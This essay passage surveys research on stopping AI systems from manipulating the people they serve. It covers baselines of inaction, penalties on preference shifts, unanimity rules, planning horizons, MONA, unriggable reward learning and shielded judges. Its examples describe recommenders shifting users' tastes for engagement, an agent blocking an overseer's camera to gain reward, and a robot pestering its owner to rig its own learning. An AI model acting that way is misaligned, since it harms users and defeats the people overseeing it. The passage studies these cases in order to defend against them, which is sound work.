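Inaction is easy to picture for a fitness app, which could stay silent. It is much harder to picture for a service people already use every day, such as a news feed, which has to show something. Researchers who study how feeds amplify content have compared them with posts in reverse chronological order, other recommenders, random posts and no platform at all. How much influence a feed appears to have can depend on the comparison. If a chronological feed would have made a reader just as angry about politics, the recommender had no influence by that standard, but it may have had a lot compared with no platform. In an example about a site that can show either news or clickbait,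 Carroll and colleagues treated showing news as inaction because they expected a site that ranks posts by votes to show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

Designers also have to decide when the inaction begins. Suppose someone has talked to a companion chatbot every day for a year. If inaction means that the chatbot stops responding tomorrow, the baseline includes the person's distress at losing it, and keeping them dependent may look beneficial by comparison. If it means that the chatbot never existed, the designers have to estimate how the person's year would have gone without it.

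Restarting the baseline every day lets small changes add up. An AI allowed to shift someone's politics by only 1% a day, relative to where they would otherwise be the next day, could shift them a long way in a year without breaking the rule. A baseline fixed on the first day would catch this, but it becomes harder to estimate as time passes.

### Penalising estimated shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to predict, before deployment, how a recommender would change people, and to train it to change them less.

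They first train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model estimates a person's current preferences from their history, and a formula turns these into the probability that the person will choose each item on the next list. The model can add its own simulated choices to the history and repeat the process, which shows how the person's preferences might develop under a new recommender.

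The researchers do not try to define bad changes. Instead, they name a few courses of change that they trust, called *safe shifts*, and penalise departures from them. One is no change from the person's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur if the person saw random items. Ideally, the researchers would use the tastes people would develop if they could see and absorb everything available. Random lists are a rough substitute that at least takes away the recommender's control over what people see. The recommender then maximises

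$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(u_t) + \hat r(u_0) + \hat r(u_t^{\text{random}})\right]$$

The three terms measure the value of the item the person chose under their present preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences a random feed would have given them. The recommender therefore does best with items that the person would like under all three sets of preferences.

In the test, each simulated user made ten choices and had a taste represented as a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. The researchers made users choose less erratically when their tastes were in two other regions, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving their tastes there.

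| Recommender | Value by present preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| One step at a time, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| One step at a time, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead shifted users' preferences into a narrow range, and the items they then chose had no value by their original preferences. With the penalty, users' preferences stayed much closer to both safe courses. The researchers call the loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30%, which a company that depends on engagement might consider large.

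These recommenders trained on the simulated users directly, and the scores use the users' true preferences. Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so the researchers repeated the test using only the model they had learned from past choices. Under that model, the unpenalised recommender scored 7.17, more than twice the true figure of 3.36, but the penalised one still scored far higher, at 15.15. In this simulation, the estimates were accurate enough to show which of the two recommenders was better, but not how badly the worse one treated users. The researchers expect real preferences to be harder to model, because they also depend on people's beliefs about the world.

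Even with perfect estimates, the penalty can miss a change in taste, because it measures such changes only through the items that people choose. If a recommender puts someone off jazz and then never shows them any, all three versions of that person may value the chosen items equally, in which case the change adds nothing to the penalty.

### Judging by the preferences a person would have had

Designers could go further and ignore the person's present preferences altogether. The AI would then be judged only by the evaluations the person would have held if it had done nothing. In Carroll and colleagues' notation, it maximises

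$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

This is close to a path-specific objective. It protects Bob from conversion, since he would have kept disliking conspiracy theories without the AI. It also avoids some of the lock-in that comes from judging by a person's initial evaluation, because the standard changes as the person would have changed on their own.

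However, it fails Derek. If the assistant did nothing, he would keep longing to be a poet, so the Derek who judges always has that ambition. The assistant therefore pushes him into a life he hates.

In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, and an AI can raise his target by making him anxious about dehydration. Left alone, he would go on wanting two, so the AI frightens him into aiming for three. He then drinks two, which his natural self considers perfect. But in his anxious state he rates this situation at −5, whereas he originally rated his life at −1.

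The rule can also trap people whom a system has already changed. Suppose the AI meets Bob when he is a conspiracy theorist, and it makes a new plan at every step. If it did nothing, he would want a conspiracy theory now and would be back to normal by the next step. The best plan is therefore to show him one more and then stop. But seeing it keeps him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, so the AI makes the same plan again and never stops.

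Even when the rule works, the standard for judging the AI's help is whatever preferences the person would have developed without the AI. If they would gradually have become a heavy drinker and come to prefer it, that preference is part of the standard.

### Forbidding any departure from the natural course

A stricter rule lets the AI maximise the person's ratings at each moment, but only with policies that leave the natural course of the person's evaluations unchanged. This rules out influence by definition. Bob keeps his views, Derek never becomes a poet, and nobody frightens the man about water. But in all five of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the AI does nothing, or shows the news that they count as doing nothing.

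What the rule would let a tutor or companion do depends on what counts as part of a person's evaluations, which the paper deliberately leaves open. If beliefs count as well as tastes, teaching someone fractions violates the rule. If only tastes count, the rule permits teaching, but it also permits lies that change what people believe without changing their tastes.

No system that talks to people could match the natural course exactly, so designers would have to decide how much difference to allow. The daily restarts described above would then matter again.

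### Letting every version of the person object

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that permits influence when nobody loses by it. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every cognitive state the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

$EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward when $\theta$ does the rating throughout. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it cannot improve for one self without making it worse for another.

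The rule extends the idea of asking people both before and after a change, and it never has to compare the strength of one self's feelings with another's. The paper shows why that helps with an example in which influence makes a person rate everything more highly:

| | Person at the start | Changed person |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nothing | 5 | 25 |
| AI influences them | 0 | 20 |

Both versions of the person would prefer that the AI do nothing. But if designers add up the ratings the person gives at each of ten steps, leaving the person alone scores 50, while influencing them nine times and then stopping scores 185. An AI maximizing this total would override the unanimous preference because the changed person gives higher ratings, whereas an AI following the unanimity rule would leave the person alone.

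Such a limit can also allow an AI to help. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI could persuade them to do either. Taylor would prefer whichever career they took up, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either one.

Agreement like this is rare. In the cases of Bob, Derek and Diana, at least one self objects to every option except inaction. Every self that some policy could bring about has a veto, however unlikely or unpleasant that self is. For example, someone who wants to stop gambling has a possible self who wants to continue, and that self can veto help with stopping. A more persuasive AI can produce more selves, so the rule would generally allow it to do less. Carroll and colleagues suggest that where no action is unambiguously good, people should reconsider whether to build the system. That could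 rule out most of what an AI meant to improve wellbeing would do.

The rule can also be too permissive, because it depends only on the outcome and not on how the AI brought it about. In the water example, this rule too lets the AI frighten the man into aiming for three. Every version of him would rather drink two units than one, so none objects.

### Penalising changes in basic values

Max Harms, who works on AI that accepts correction from people, suggested a stopgap in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024). It compares a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalises the AI for any difference. The penalty applies to good counsel as well as manipulation because Harms did not know how to separate the two formally. Harms admitted that this discourages even a harmless talk about the history of philosophy that might help people develop in ways they would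 welcome.

Steven Byrnes thought this understated the downside, since telling people true facts can change what they want. Harms replied that the penalty is for changing *terminal* values, the things someone wants for their own sake. If an AI tells you that the shop is closed, you no longer want to go there, but you still want dinner, so the stopgap permits the AI to tell you. Harms does worry about an AI that changes people's terminal values by telling them a series of facts, and wants the penalty to apply there. Byrnes then accepted that he might have overstated the objection.

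The reply makes the proposal much more usable. A tutor could teach maths and a companion could cheer someone up, because neither has to change what the person ultimately cares about. But the same distinction also allows flattery, false reassurance and lies about a hotel booking, which mostly affect moods and ordinary beliefs, so the penalty would need separate rules about honesty. The AI would also have to tell terminal values from plans, which people often can't do for themselves. Someone who gives up a career in law after learning what the work is like may have dropped a plan for being useful, or may have stopped wanting the thing they had cared about most.

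Byrnes considered a different baseline, the conclusion the person would reach after unlimited time to reflect in good conditions. Pushing them towards that conclusion would count as counsel, and pushing them away from it as manipulation. Byrnes thought this baseline worth considering but had no idea how to train an AI to have an objective based on it.

### Limiting how far ahead the AI plans

Changing someone usually takes time and costs something at first, so an AI that plans only a few steps ahead has less opportunity to do it and less to gain from it. Carroll and colleagues prove a result about the opposite case. Suppose that a person can be in one of two cognitive states, that the AI can move them permanently from the first to the second, and that nothing happens by chance. Let $\bar r_{\text{changed}}$ be a long-run average rating per step that the AI can achieve after the change, and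 $\bar r_{\text{same}}$ the best it can achieve without ever making the change. If

$$\bar r_{\text{changed}} - \bar r_{\text{same}} > \epsilon$$

for some positive $\epsilon$, then an AI that maximises the person's ratings at each moment will make the change whenever its horizon is long enough.

As with Bob, the change causes a one-time loss, while the benefit keeps growing. If an AI loses 1,000 points by upsetting someone and then gains one extra point a day, it comes out ahead in under three years. Over a long enough horizon, any steady gain will exceed any one-time loss.

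A short horizon can be worse when the harm comes later. Clickbait gets a click today and makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. With invented numbers that fit the paper's story:

| | Trusting reader | Disillusioned reader |
|---|---|---|
| Site shows news | 2 | 0.5 |
| Site shows clickbait | 3 | 0 |

Suppose clickbait leaves a reader disillusioned and news restores their trust. A recommender that looks one step ahead shows a trusting reader clickbait, then news, and keeps alternating, for an average score of 1.75 per step. One that looks two steps ahead shows news first, because news followed by clickbait scores 5 and the reverse order scores 3.5. It plans again at every step and makes the same choice, so it keeps showing news and averages 2 per step.

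YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that lengthening the horizon may remove one kind of influence but make another possible, since a system that can plan over months could learn to make people addicted. They also construct a case in which influencing the person is best for every odd horizon and leaving them alone is best for every even one. No single horizon is safe in general, so designers have to know which kinds of influence they are worried about.

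It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video separately, picking the one it predicted would lead to the most viewing over the whole session. After engineers deploy such a system, they retrain it on what users did next and deploy it again. Carroll and colleagues point out that this loop is a standard way to solve a long-term planning problem. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining produces the same behaviour as planning over the whole session, even though the system still picks one video at a time.

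### Short horizons with an overseer's foresight

MONA uses an overseer's foresight to make up for the agent's short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon and the foresight in their grid world to see how much of each an agent needs. The agent is supposed to push in one box, but it can block the camera and be rewarded for pushing in two.

With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box and stopped, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. The researchers then added random errors to the approval. The agent with the shortest horizon failed at the task more often, but even with large errors the researchers could still find a somewhat longer horizon at which the agent completed the task without cheating. An overseer's foresight can therefore be quite poor and still be useful, at least in a world this simple.

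To use MONA on a chatbot, designers would have to decide what counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues say a step should be safely shorter than the time the AI would need to do unacceptable harm. If a step is an hour-long session instead of a single reply, training can reward gradual persuasion over that hour.

MONA still rewards flattery, even when each step is short. One proposed remedy is to show overseers a simulation of what happens after the user takes the advice, so that they rate its results rather than how pleasing it sounds. Farquhar and colleagues think this is risky for more capable systems, because approval would then depend on outcomes, as it did in the loan task with the frozen copy. They would rather keep relying on the overseer's foresight and deal with flattery in other ways, such as helping overseers judge individual replies better.

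The problem can also return when an overseer gets better foresight from another source. The researchers imagine an overseer who uses a prediction market to forecast how well each loan summary will turn out. Traders might notice that the summary secretly signals the applicant's nationality, expect a high score, and bid up the price. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it. A market on whether users will be satisfied next month would have the same weakness, because traders who noticed that a chatbot was making people dependent would expect good ratings.

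MONA also keeps an AI from learning good strategies that no overseer would recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues compare these to a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later thought brilliant. In early 2025 they did not recommend MONA for current systems because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' cheating.

### Rewards that the AI cannot influence

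The limits so far mostly concern what the AI does to a person after someone has chosen its objective. An assistant that is still learning what its owner wants can also influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), by Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg, defines two properties that a learning process should have.

An imaginary household robot has to find out whether its owner wants tea or coffee, which are equally likely, and then make it. It gets 5 points for making coffee if it has concluded that the owner wants coffee, and 2 for making tea if it has concluded that the owner wants tea. If it asks honestly, it averages 3.5 points. If it can pester the owner into saying "coffee" and lose only 1 point for doing so, it gets 4. The pestering wastes a point under either goal, since the robot could have made the same coffee without it. Armstrong and colleagues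 show that an agent may make this kind of sacrifice, giving up reward under every goal it might have, to steer its learning toward a goal that offers more reward.

A process is *unriggable* if nothing the agent does can change what it expects to conclude on average. That rules out the pestering, but the agent may still be able to reverse the conclusions. Suppose the house always runs out of whichever drink the owner wants. Before asking, the robot can decide to record the opposite of the owner's answer. It will conclude "coffee" half the time either way, so this meets the definition. But it will now always conclude that the owner wants the drink in the cupboard, when they want the other one.

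A process is *uninfluenceable* if its conclusions depend only on background facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change, such as what the owner would have answered if the robot had followed some default behaviour. The robot then cannot influence whether coffee is the right answer. But designers have to settle a great deal beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify the process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Even an instruction to ask a parent requires a precise definition of "ask" and "parent". This is a bigger drawback for goals about mental states, because people would want to correct the AI as they learned more about what was good for them.

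### The heroin example

An uninfluenceable process can still go wrong if it draws the wrong conclusions from the facts. In *Heroin model*, Armstrong describes an AI that treats a person's preferences as a fixed historical fact but acts as if it were manipulating them.

The AI can force heroin on someone or leave them alone. The person can then respond in five ways, ranging from desperately seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. Someone forced to take it will desperately seek more, while someone left alone will moderately avoid it. The AI considers simple preferences, such as always disliking heroin, and conditional ones, such as loving it if forced to take it and mildly disliking it otherwise. It also assumes that people act rationally on their preferences.

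At first, the AI knows only that people tend to think heroin is bad, so it leaves the person alone. Then it learns exactly how people behave both on and off heroin, and only the conditional preference fits that behavior. By that preference, someone on heroin is getting what they badly want, while someone left alone satisfies only a mild wish to avoid it. The AI concludes that it should force heroin on the person, and that they wanted this all along.

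The mistake is assuming that people are rational. Heroin replaces what the person wanted, so their later craving is not evidence of their real preferences. The AI got worse as its predictions improved, and more observation can't correct the mistake, because any behaviour fits some conditional preference.

A commenter doubted that this amounted to manipulation. The person never chooses whether to be forced, so their behaviour is equally consistent with a preference that rates life on heroin highly and one that subtracts 1,000 points from it. Whether the AI forces heroin on them therefore depends on its starting assumptions. Armstrong proposed treating desperate seeking as a sign of high reward. The commenter answered that it could equally mean that going without heroin has become terrible, and suggested looking at whether people try to cause the change themselves. If they try neither to cause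 it nor to prevent it, the AI should value both situations equally and would have no reason to interfere.

The objection refutes the claim that such an AI must force heroin on people. It doesn't make the AI safe, because the AI could still start with the bad assumption, regardless of the data. The commenter's suggestion would help with real drugs, which people try to get or avoid, but it would help less with changes people don't expect, such as a slow loss of interest in their friends.

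### Judges whom the AI has not influenced

If an AI can win approval by changing the people who judge it, designers could choose judges it has had no chance to change. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) is an Alignment Research Center report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. One of its appendices, on avoiding subtle manipulation, relies on people shielded from the AI's influence.

For Bob, the judges might be people who have never used his feed, or a record of what he would have said before he used it. His enthusiasm as a conspiracy theorist would no longer count in the AI's favour. Unlike a comparison with inaction, this approach could permit large changes the judges thought were good. They could allow Diana's trainer to get her off the sofa but forbid the AI to frighten a man about water, because they could consider how the AI brought each change about.

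Judges who are shielded from the AI's influence still need to know what it did. If they read the conversations that changed Bob, the same arguments may work on them. If they read a summary, its author decides what they notice, so an AI that writes the summary can influence them. Shielding also keeps out good influence. Someone who has spent a year in therapy may have learned things about their own life that their earlier self would reject, and that a panel of strangers might reject too.
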